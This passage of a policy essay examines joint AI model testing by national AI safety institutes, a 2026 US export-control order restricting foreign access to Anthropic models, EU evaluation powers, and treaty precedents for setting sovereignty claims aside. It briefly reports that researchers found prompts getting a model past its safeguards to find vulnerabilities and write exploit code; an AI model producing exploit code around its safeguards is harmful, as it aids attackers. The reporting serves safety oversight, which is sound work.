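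Language comparisons were noisy too. Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the simulated tool the task relied on, so the tool failed. With 156 tasks, a difference of two percentage points is only about three tasks. One automated judge disagreed with human graders on 15 to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41%. Both generally did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin both were stricter than the humans.

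Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the cyber strand on two open models. Each started from the same settings, then varied different ones. Doubling the text an agent could process in one attempt produced almost no additional successes. Making the output more random made one model less accurate but hardly affected the other. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* also reports that the agents encountered bugs in the test environment on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. These tasks were still solvable, but the bugs may have lowered the scores, so the success rate alone could make a model look safer than it is.

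### Who runs the tests

More members worked on the exercises than controlled them. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) coded each member's role from the published reports. The pilot report named only the three members that led the pilot, so the other seven members could have a recorded role in at most two exercises.

| Institute | Exercises with a recorded role | Exercises led, in whole or part | Exercises in which it ran models |
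|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

For the third exercise, Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated the whole set into Kiswahili and graded the answers. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and wrote the grading guides. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues conclude that Kenya gained more say over the content of the tests but not over the means of running them.

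The evidence comes only from documents, which may not record every role a member played, and Canada or Kenya may have preferred to specialise. Letting one institute run everything is also cheaper and reduces accidental differences between runs. But a member that only grades another's output must trust that the other tested the right model with the right settings. Partners may readily accept this, but governments in a serious dispute would probably each want to run the test themselves, an arrangement Australia and Japan used in the second exercise.

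Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found no further published exercise by October 2026, so the Network's visible output since July 2025 has been guidance on testing rather than new joint tests.

### What the members have agreed on

The general principles in the consensus document of February 2026 are that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, check transcripts for errors, report uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures. The members left open whether a test needs a risk model (a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm), how to test a whole product rather than the model inside it, and how much to publish when a method might help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

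The best-practice guide of July 2026 turns some of these principles into instructions. Evaluators should refine their prompts on one part of the questions, typically 70 to 80%, and report the score only on the rest. Otherwise the prompts may be fitted to the scored questions and overstate the model's ability. Evaluators should also compare automated judges with human graders on a sample, since automated judges repeatedly missed harmful answers in the exercises. Finally, they should record the model's version, the provider and all relevant settings. The GSM8K discrepancy would have been much harder to explain if the settings had not been recorded.

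The International Network's members have tried more kinds of testing together than they have agreed to recommend. Their guide excludes agents and most safeguard testing, although the second joint exercise tested safeguards and the third tested agents. It also leaves out how to interpret results, which was among the priorities in San Francisco twenty months earlier. The members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

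Individual institutes published their own answers to some of the open questions. Canada's institute recommended sharing methods openly but withholding sensitive material, such as datasets on biological or cyber threats. France's institute advised evaluators with limited resources to start by asking which decision a test will inform, and for whom. Publishing separately let each institute take a position without requiring the other nine to endorse it.

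The Network's own reports don't fully meet its standard of reproducibility. The report on the second exercise names the two models, Mistral (from a French company) and Gemma (from Google, an American company), but doesn't show which one got which score. The report on the third names none of the models tested, so an outsider cannot repeat that exercise from the report alone. Neither report explains the anonymity, but it meant that no member had to publish a bad result about a named company from another member's territory.

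### Does it work only among allies?

A sceptic could object that the Network works only because its members are mostly allies and the tasks are not sensitive. The point about the tasks is largely right, since the institutes mostly tested models that anyone could download, mainly with public questions and simulated tools. No member stood to gain much over the others from the results, so even a suspicious government had little reason to refuse. Adan, Guest and Araujo had expected institutes to share methods for evaluating national-security risks only with institutes whose governments already shared intelligence with their own. They also warned that companies might be less willing to let an institute test their models if it passed the results on. Apart from France's cyber benchmark, the exercises offer little evidence against either expectation.

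The point about alliances is weaker, because an alliance is not enough to secure cooperation on sensitive tests. The American government has blocked the British institute's early access to models, despite the two countries' close security ties. Membership did not guarantee participation in the easier work either. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, then hosted the San Diego meeting five months later. The other nine members could go ahead without it, partly because nothing in the exercise required its permission.

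The Network also includes Japan and South Korea, which both claim a small group of islets known as Takeshima in Japan and Dokdo in Korea. South Korea controls them. Both countries' institutes translated cyber benchmarks for the second exercise and checked English gradings for the third, and neither task depended on who owns the islets. This is direct evidence that states can test models together without first settling a sovereignty dispute, although it is a fairly easy case, because both countries are American allies and the dispute has nothing to do with AI.

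The Network is no guide to whether rivals would do the same, since China is not a member and no two members are comparable rivals. The American aim of countering authoritarian influence would also make it awkward to invite China to join. But the first exercise did not depend on the Network's membership. Two rival governments could each download the same public model, run the same public questions on their own computers, and exchange code and logs until they understood any difference in their scores. Neither would have to enter the other's territory, recognise its authority over a developer or accept its view of what to do about the result.

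Such a test would help them agree on how to measure a model, but they would learn little from it about the unreleased models that worry governments most. Evaluators need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, and the developer's home state may forbid that cooperation.

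## How governments control foreign evaluators' access to models

A developer's home state can stop a foreign evaluation by ordering the developer, whose staff and servers are within its jurisdiction, to cut off the evaluators' access. The United States did this in June 2026 with an export-control order to Anthropic. By September it was restricting Britain's AI Security Institute with only a request. The European Union, by contrast, claims that a developer who sells a model in Europe must let European officials test it, wherever the developer is based.

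### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cyber security. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords that the British institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to both models before release. The institute had also helped to look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards by attacking them, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

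Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found prompts that got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much this mattered. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, compared the result to a working cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused either to fix the flaw or to withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them too. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, reports that all eight other models it tried could write the same exploit code.

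Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before exporting either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). The letter also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

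That sentence of the letter makes no exception for allied governments. British evaluators who had tested the models before release needed a licence, just as anyone in Moscow did. The timing was unfortunate because the dispute depended on a technical question, what the bypass let a user do, and these evaluators could have given an informed outside opinion. The American centre did test Fable's old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says the centre's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

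The administration lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June a second letter allowed organisations named in an annex, and their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). On 30 June, 18 days after Anthropic had pulled Fable 5, the government removed the controls on that model too (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. It had also promised American government testers earlier access to its most capable models, with staff and computing power to help them.

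Foreign users regained only some of their access at first. A set of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5, while Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government about international partners. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the licence requirements again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026).

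### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. Under these rules, BIS can send a company a confidential "is informed" letter telling it that it now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without prior public comment. BIS has used such letters fairly often to stop semiconductor sales to particular buyers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains. The letter to Anthropic, by contrast, covered every foreigner in the world.

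Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds the department cited for its worldwide ban. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which is an odd basis for a ban that broad because it covers goods and technology that might end up with military intelligence services in a short list of countries, including China and Russia.

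Both grounds require an export, re-export or transfer. Nothing has to cross a border, because the regulations also recognise a "deemed export", in which someone releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. A British team that flew to California to work on the developer's premises could therefore still need a licence, but only if it received "technology" or source code. Lawyers disagree about whether using an AI model amounts to that.

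Rozenshtein separates the model's weights, its outputs and access to the running model. The weights are the easiest to control, since they are the technology itself. But they stay on the company's servers when customers use the model remotely, so a control on the weights would mainly affect the company's own foreign staff. Outputs might qualify as technology because the regulations define it as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and a model can produce instructions for a cyberattack. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any such outputs.

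Remote access is the hardest of these to justify treating as an export. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of software as outside export control, and companies have relied on them since. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring foreign remote access under export control law. The bill was still pending at the end of June, when the law firm Mayer Brown argued that its existence implies Congress thought the department lacked this power.

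The government's best reply is probably distillation, which means asking a model a vast number of questions and training a second model on the answers. If a rival can copy a model's abilities this way, giving it access is a little like handing over the model. The Harvard Law Review essay answers with an analogy from the same regulations. They exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. I find this persuasive as a reading of the present rules, but less so as a guide to what they should be, since distillation may transfer far more than reverse engineering does.

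The more thorough the evaluation, the firmer the home state's legal grounds for stopping it. Banning a team in London from querying a model rests on the most doubtful reading of the law, because the team receives only answers and never sees the weights. The rules plainly cover giving a team source code or weights, and white-box access through a controlled interface falls somewhere in between. Published weights are an exception because the regulations exempt widely available software. That exemption probably protects the kind of test the International Network's members have run on downloadable models.

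### Who could review the order

A developer that receives such a letter can apply for a licence, negotiate, or use the administrative appeal listed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appeals and Judicial Review*. Going to court is harder than it would be against most agencies, because the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts most export-control decisions from the law companies usually use to challenge federal agencies. The developer can still argue that the department exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution. But if the decision relied on classified information, the government may show that information to the judge without showing it to the developer, under BIS's *Judicial review of agency action*.

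Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June over losing access to Anthropic's Fable model. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the loss did it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm. Legion argued, among other things, that the order exceeded the department's authority. The case ended after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. The case therefore did not settle whether access is an export.

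Four members of Congress asked the Commerce Department what evidence supported the order, who had done the technical evaluations, whether other models had the same abilities, and what would persuade the department to lift the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires before it controls an emerging technology.

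None of these routes suits a foreign evaluator. The order goes to the developer, the developer may prefer to negotiate quietly, and an 18-day ban will usually end before a court can rule on it. A foreign government's practical remedy is diplomacy, which Britain used in the autumn.

### The request about the British institute

In late September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the British institute until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. A senior American official justified the request by saying "they're American companies" and called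 it the policy for every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

The official cited no statute, and none is needed to make a request. The institute had no legal right to access that it could invoke in response, because developers give it access voluntarily. When a member of parliament asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister replied that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). The events of June also gave companies good reason to comply with a request. OpenAI had already done so on 26 June, when it limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

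The restriction's start date is less clear. The earliest sign is from 1 September, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to "a set of U.S. organizations" but did not give it to the institute. Yet the institute had tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their June release, and it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its September release. If the policy covered every new frontier model, American testers may have finished testing these three first. Alternatively, the administration may have tightened its policy over the summer. Anthropic gave the institute no explanation for withholding Mythos 5.1, so the link to the request is likely but unconfirmed.

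The institute is therefore known to have missed one model, and its access to others is in doubt. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described the September news as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, and left it uncertain whether the institute would test the models released on 22 September. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it could still test a range of models that represent jumps in capability across the industry. This is a fair point if Mythos 5.1 was a small improvement on Mythos 5, but one purpose of an evaluation is to find out how large the improvement was.

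In an earlier test, the institute had found the first Mythos model substantially more capable at cyber offence than anything it had assessed before. Ministers used that finding to warn companies in the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*. A delayed test gives a government less time to issue such a warning.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its position, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, confirmed the next day that the institute would again test leading models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that when asked how long this would last, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed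 about the permanence of any outcome".

### What the European Union can demand

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, legally binds any provider that places a general-purpose model on the European market, including those based outside the Union. The European Commission, the Union's executive, has been able to enforce the rules for such models since 2 August 2026.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require documents and other information from a model's provider. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, the large-scale dangers the Act associates with the most capable models, especially after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. It can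 demand access through the provider's programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code, so an evaluation could go well beyond black-box testing.

Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the provider to comply with its obligations, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 allows it to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access for an evaluation.

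These powers apply to models on the European market, so they give the Commission no clear right to test a model before its release, which the British institute has often done by agreement. They were also only ten weeks old when Britain regained its access, so no enforcement record yet showed how the Commission would treat a developer whose own government had told it to refuse.

### When a ban meets a demand

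Suppose the order to Anthropic had come in late August, after the Commission had asked to evaluate Fable 5. The Commission's officials are foreign persons under the American definition. Anthropic would have risked criminal penalties at home if it gave them access without a licence, and a European fine if it refused. Each government would have had a recognised basis for jurisdiction, since the developer is American and the sales are in Europe.

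In reality the controls on Fable ended a month before the Commission's enforcement powers began. Whether a conflict arises in future depends largely on how the developer has released the model:

| Release | European power to demand a test | American power to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Hardly needed, since evaluators can download the model | Very little, since no one can recall the weights |
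| Sold in Europe, weights private | Yes | An order to the developer, on disputed legal grounds |
| American organisations only | Probably none | Can keep the release domestic |
| Not yet released | Probably none | An order or a request to the developer |

American and European law conflict directly only when a developer sells a model in Europe without publishing its weights. The United States then has more leverage, because it can reach the company's staff and servers. The Commission's threat to close the European market has little effect if an American order has already made the developer leave it, as happened with Fable in June. The threat is more serious when the order shuts out only European government evaluators and still lets European customers use the model.

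The Commission could reduce the conflict without giving up its claim. It has discretion over fines and must keep them proportionate, so it could treat an American order as a reason for leniency. It might also appoint American citizens as its independent experts, although their report could contain information that needs a licence. The simplest solution would be to get an American licence for the evaluation, but applying for one would concede in practice that the United States decides whether Europe may test a model sold in Europe.

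### Security and guaranteed access

The security case for restricting evaluators is strongest just before a release. A model that can find unknown flaws in common software is dangerous until someone fixes those flaws, and each additional team with access raises the risk that the model or its findings will leak. In June, an American official told Axios that Anthropic's most powerful model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

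This is a much better reason to delay access to sensitive models briefly than to ban it indefinitely. British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, so a delay that protects American systems leaves an ally's systems exposed for longer. It is also a weak reason to keep evaluators from a model that the public can already use, unless the evaluators want access without the safeguards.

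Guaranteed access is also useful because a home government may have other motives. The Trump administration had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. This history makes a second opinion from evaluators outside the dispute more valuable, although Amazon's report was real and none of this proves that the administration acted out of spite.

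It is hard to decide which governments should get the guarantee. Any large market could copy the European law, and giving twenty governments deep access to the same model would create a serious risk of theft. A rule based on where a model is sold would exclude some rivals, since Anthropic already prohibits the use of its products from within China, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). But the rule would still cover many governments whose security no one has checked.

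A fixed waiting period would probably resolve most of these concerns. The home state would test first, for perhaps 30 days, and named foreign evaluators would then receive access unless the home state gave a specific written reason to refuse. The home government would have to promise this access itself, because a developer could not keep such a promise if the government ordered it to withhold the model. The US government could accept this rule for British evaluators without much difficulty, but it is unlikely to name a Chinese institute.

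## Treaties that set a sovereignty claim aside

States could agree on a fixed waiting period for foreign evaluators without settling whether the home state has the right to make them wait. Governments have cooperated despite such disagreements under without-prejudice clauses. The best-known example is the Antarctic Treaty. Twelve states signed it in December 1959, a few years after an attempt to settle part of the underlying dispute in court had failed.

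### Three claims to one peninsula

Britain, Argentina and Chile all claim the Antarctic Peninsula, which extends towards South America. Britain claims the sector from 20° to 80° west, Argentina from 25° to 74° and Chile from 53° to 90°, so all three claims overlap between 53° and 74°. Each country built stations there, partly to show that it governed the area. In 1952 Argentine forces at Hope Bay, near the tip of the peninsula, fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party that was unloading supplies.

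In 1955 Britain asked the International Court of Justice to declare Argentina's and Chile's encroachments illegal and invalid, according to *The British title to sovereignty in the Falkland Islands Dependencies*. But the Court can only judge states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Chile replied in July that the application was unfounded, and Argentina refused to accept jurisdiction in August, as the International Court of Justice's *Antarctica (United Kingdom v. Chile)* records. The Court removed both cases from its list in March 1956, finding in the Chilean case that it could "take no further steps" without Chile's acceptance (International Court of Justice, 1956).

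Argentina and Chile may have refused because they objected to letting anyone else decide the status of land they regarded as their own, not necessarily because they expected to lose. Either way, scientific cooperation would have waited indefinitely if it had depended on a ruling.

### What Article IV protects

Seven of the Antarctic Treaty's twelve signatories claimed territory in Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and Britain. Arctic Portal's *International Agreements* explains that other states recognise no claims, while the United States and Russia maintain that they have a "basis of claim". Article IV of *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), in the United Nations Treaty Series, had to be acceptable to all of them, and each part addresses a different government's concern.

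| Part of Article IV | Rule | Who needed it most |
|---|---|---|
| 1(a) | No party gives up a claim it has already made | The seven claimants |
| 1(b) | No party gives up or weakens any grounds it has for a claim | The United States and the Soviet Union |
| 1(c) | No party changes its position on whether other states' claims are valid | States that reject every claim, and claimants that reject each other's |
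| 2, first sentence | No activity during the life of the treaty supports or undermines a claim, or creates sovereignty | States with a rival's station on land they claim |
| 2, second sentence | No party makes a new claim or enlarges an old one during the life of the treaty | States that feared a rush for land |

Paragraph 1 protects a state's legal position when it signs the treaty, and paragraph 2 protects it afterwards. In international law, a state can strengthen its title by openly governing a place for a long time while its rival stays quiet. Before the treaty, Britain had a reason to build more huts, and Argentina had a reason to protest against each one. Under paragraph 2, neither a British hut nor Argentina's tolerance of it counts as evidence in the dispute. Under the same rule, a state that policed a shared AI laboratory on disputed land would not strengthen its legal claim.

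The protection may not last, because the ban on new claims ends if the treaty does. Activities carried out while the treaty was in force should still not count afterwards, but a government could argue that a treaty that has ended no longer binds it. A cautious claimant therefore has some reason to keep its stations open.

### An inspection at Hope Bay

Article VII lets observers visit any station without permission from a territorial sovereign. Article IV would achieve little if they needed that permission, since the parties disagree about who the sovereign is. Each state with a vote at the treaty's regular meetings may name observers from among its own nationals, who have "complete freedom of access at any time" to all of Antarctica. The original signatories have a vote, and a state that joins later has one while it carries out substantial research there.

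Suppose Britain decides to inspect Esperanza, the Argentine army's station at Hope Bay. Britain sends the names of its observers to the other voting states. It needs no consent from Argentina or from Chile, which claims the same ground. The treaty allows soldiers to support science but bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, so Argentina must already have told the other parties that the station exists and what military personnel it has brought in. The observers can compare that notice with what they find. They may enter any building, look at any equipment and board any ship unloading there.

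During the visit, one of the British observers injures an Argentine technician in a fight. Argentina and Chile could each claim the right to try him because each considers the site its own territory. Article VIII lets only Britain try him, because observers, their staff and exchanged scientists are subject solely to their own country's jurisdiction while they are in Antarctica to do their work. The partners in the International Space Station also divide criminal jurisdiction by nationality.

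If the technician started the fight, Article VIII does not settle which state has jurisdiction over him, because he is neither an observer nor an exchanged scientist. The treaty only requires the states concerned to consult immediately. The drafters set a firm rule for the few people whose work depended on it and left the general question of jurisdiction open.

Britain then sends its report to the other voting states. The treaty sets no penalty for a bad report. If Britain and Argentina disagree about whether some equipment is military, they must try to resolve the dispute peacefully, and it can go to the International Court of Justice only if both agree. The inspection can go ahead even if Argentina tells its public that it let British visitors onto Argentine soil under a treaty it chose to sign, while Britain says that its officials inspected British territory.

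This works partly because the right of inspection is in the founding treaty and each state can use it alone. Article IX even lets states use the treaty's rights before anyone has approved measures to facilitate them. An AI evaluation body could likewise put the right to test in its founding agreement. Unlimited access would be much harder to copy, because a research station has few secrets compared with an AI laboratory or the sites that nuclear and chemical inspectors visit.

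### Consensus and the blocked reserves

Setting sovereignty aside does not help states agree on new rules. Under Article IX of the Antarctic Treaty, a measure takes effect only when all the states entitled to take part in the meeting have approved it. The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources, which regulates fishing in the surrounding ocean under a separate 1980 convention, also decides by consensus (Bloom, Press and Goldsworthy, *China and Russia Threaten a Fundamental Principle of the Antarctic Treaty*, 2024). Consensus reassures claimants because a majority cannot impose rules on land or waters that a claimant considers its own. But it also lets any other member block a measure for reasons unrelated to sovereignty.

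In 2009 the Commission committed to creating a network of marine reserves across the Southern Ocean. It has created two, the more recent in 2016. Its 27 members met in Hobart in October 2026 and failed to agree on a new reserve for the tenth consecutive year, as Heath reports in *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* (2026). Argentina and Chile had proposed protecting 456,000 square kilometres off the Antarctic Peninsula. China and Russia blocked the plan, according to UA.News' *CCAMLR fails to agree on marine protected areas and krill rules*, which relays a report by Mongabay.

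Argentina and Chile both claim the land beside the proposed reserve but put the plan forward together, so their territorial dispute was not the obstacle. The disagreement is about fishing for krill, a small crustacean that whales and penguins eat and that companies turn into fish feed and food supplements. China's fleet took 37% of the catch in 2025. Russia's fisheries institute argues that governments often use conservation as a pretext for closing potential fishing grounds, according to Newsinfo's *Криль оказался между сетями и запретами*. Campaigners and most members think China and Russia are protecting their fleets.

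The effect of a consensus rule also depends on what happens when members fail to agree. Since 1991 the Commission has capped krill catches in the Atlantic sector at 620,000 tonnes a year. In 2009 it added a rule that spread the catch across the region, so that fleets would not take too much from any one feeding ground. That rule lapsed in 2024 when China and Russia blocked its renewal. Bloom and colleagues point out that fleets could then take the whole 620,000 tonnes from a single place. The overall cap did not need renewal, so it stayed in place in 2026 when members failed to agree on a Norwegian proposal to allow larger catches.

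After some 15 years in which China and Russia thwarted most plans for Antarctic marine reserves, China has proposed one itself, as Walters writes in *China’s Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name* (2026). The reserve would last for 20 years, after which a single member could block its renewal, according to UA.News' *China proposes 127,000 km² Antarctic reserve*. The Ross Sea reserve also has a time limit, of 35 years. But an AI evaluation body that decides by consensus should be careful with expiry dates. If evaluators' access expires every two years, one member can end it by refusing to renew it. If access continues until everyone agrees to end it, that member can only block its expansion to new kinds of test.

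### The South Atlantic fisheries formula

Britain and Argentina borrowed much of Article IV for a dispute in which one side was firmly in control. They had fought a war in 1982 over the Falkland Islands, which Britain governs and Argentina claims as the Malvinas. When their diplomats met in Madrid seven years later, they began by agreeing on a formula for sovereignty. The two governments' *Joint Statement of 19 October 1989* said that nothing in the meetings would change either side's position on the islands and the surrounding waters, or count as recognition of the other side's position. It added that no activity "as a consequence and in implementation of anything agreed" would support or undermine either position.

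Officials called this the sovereignty umbrella. In November 1990, the two governments used it to announce a temporary total ban on fishing in a defined area and to promise cooperation on conservation (Hansard, 1990). They also set up the South Atlantic Fisheries Commission. For fifteen years the commission did useful work, mainly on Illex squid, which migrate through waters that both governments regulate. As late as July 2005, it praised the early-warning system for squid stocks and recommended more research on southern blue whiting (MercoPress, *Further squid and blue whiting surveys recommended*, 2005).

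The commission broke down that December. Argentina called a meeting to discuss how a "prolonged list of unilateral British decisions" had affected the commission's mandate. It objected mainly to the Falklands government's plan to issue long-term fishing licences. Britain sent two embassy officials without the usual scientists, and the sides could not agree on an agenda, according to MercoPress' *Falklands' fisheries* (2005). British sources said their government was disappointed and remained fully committed to the commission, as MercoPress' *South Atlantic fisheries* (2005) reports.

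The formula's wording helps explain why it did not limit this quarrel. Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty covers every activity in Antarctica, whereas the Madrid formula covers only activities that carry out what the two governments have agreed. It does not cover a fishing licence that the Falklands government issues on its own, so Argentina had to protest, because its silence might later look like acceptance. The formula also had no equivalent of the Antarctic Treaty's ban on new or larger claims. On the day the two governments published the formula, Britain's chief negotiator announced that Britain would extend the territorial sea around the islands from three to twelve nautical miles.

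Politics in Buenos Aires probably mattered at least as much as the wording. The scientific subcommittee resumed meeting in 2018 under a more conservative government and had met three times by July 2019, according to MercoPress' *Meeting in Buenos Aires of the Scientific Sub Committee* (2019). Búsqueda's *Las tensiones en las Malvinas desatan el caos pesquero*, a Financial Times report in Spanish, attributes the end of both periods of cooperation to left-wing Peronist leaders, who tend to press the Argentine claim harder. The wording was the same when cooperation stopped and when it resumed, so it cannot explain the timing alone. But under that wording, each new Argentine government had new British decisions to object to.

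In 2025, British and Argentine officials informally discussed sharing information about foreign fishing vessels, but the Sea Lion oil project north of the islands has apparently ended even those talks. Argentina asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which decides disputes under the UN's maritime convention, to halt the project. MercoPress' *Law of the sea tribunal rejects Argentina's bid to halt Sea Lion* (2026) reports that the tribunal refused by 18 votes to 3 on 28 November 2026. Argentina had relied largely on the rights of a coastal state. The judges found that they could not rule on those rights without first deciding which state has sovereignty over the islands, and the convention gives them no power to decide that.

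Britain said the order confirmed the strength of its legal case, while Argentina's President Javier Milei said the tribunal had recognised that a sovereignty dispute exists. A separate arbitral tribunal will still consider the merits. The Lowy Institute's *Sea Lion* suggests that Argentina could recast its arguments to avoid the territorial question, as the Philippines did in the case it won against China in 2016. An AI evaluation agreement could run into the same difficulty if it sent disputes to judges who may interpret the agreement but not decide who has authority over a developer. Its drafters would need to define the evaluators' rights without terms such as "the competent government", which judges could not apply without knowing which government that is.

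### The seismic survey that a court struck down

In March 2005 the state oil companies of China, the Philippines and Vietnam agreed to survey about 143,000 square kilometres of the South China Sea together for three years. They would share seismic data, which geologists use to look for oil and gas. The agreement included a statement that signing it would not undermine any government's basic position on the sea.

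Many Filipinos thought it did so anyway. Critics argued that much of the survey area was within the Philippines' exclusive economic zone, the belt of up to 200 nautical miles in which a coastal state controls natural resources. They said the government had treated Philippine waters as disputed by agreeing to survey them jointly. Members of the Philippine Congress asked the Supreme Court to annul the agreement in May 2008, and the parties let it expire that summer.

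The Court ruled in January 2023 that the agreement had been unconstitutional from the start. The Philippine constitution puts the exploration of natural resources under the state's full control and lets foreign companies take part only under strict conditions, which the agreement did not meet. The Court held that a search for oil was exploration, whatever the parties called it, and rejected the government's argument that a seismic survey was research that came before exploration.

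The survey was long finished, but the ruling constrains any Philippine government that wants to try another. It also shows a limit of without-prejudice clauses, which govern what states may argue against one another but do not release officials from their own constitution. Domestic law usually assumes that the country's claim is valid, so a court may apply that law in disputed waters as it would on land. Domestic law can also limit joint AI evaluation. Even if an American official signed an agreement on joint tests, a developer might still need an export licence before giving foreign evaluators access to a model.

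### A without-prejudice clause for AI evaluation

In plain words, a clause for joint evaluation could read as follows:

1. A party or developer that opens a model to evaluators, once or many times, gives them no right to further access.
2. Taking part creates no duty to license the export, release or sale of a model. Applying for a licence is not an admission that the law required one.
3. Taking part, or signing a joint report, does not recognise any state, government, border or claim to authority over a developer.
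4. No party may use a test, a refusal to test, or another party's silence about any measure affecting a developer as evidence for or against a claim to authority.
5. Once the parties have agreed on a test, none of them will impose a new restriction on it until it is finished.
6. Before each test, every party confirms in writing that its own law allows the test.

The rule on licences would help most with the conflict between American and European law. The European Commission could apply for an American licence to evaluate a model on sale in Europe without conceding that it needed one, and the American government could grant the licence without conceding that it had to. The rule would therefore remove the legal drawback of the simplest solution to that conflict, although European officials might still dislike having to ask.

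The rule on evidence is deliberately wider than the Madrid formula. It also covers silence about unilateral measures, so a government would not have to protest every new export control to preserve its position. The rule applies only to claims about authority, so a state that learns from a joint test that a model can plan cyberattacks could still restrict the model under its own law. This may discourage developers' home states from joining, because a without-prejudice clause cannot protect a developer from a finding that its product is dangerous.

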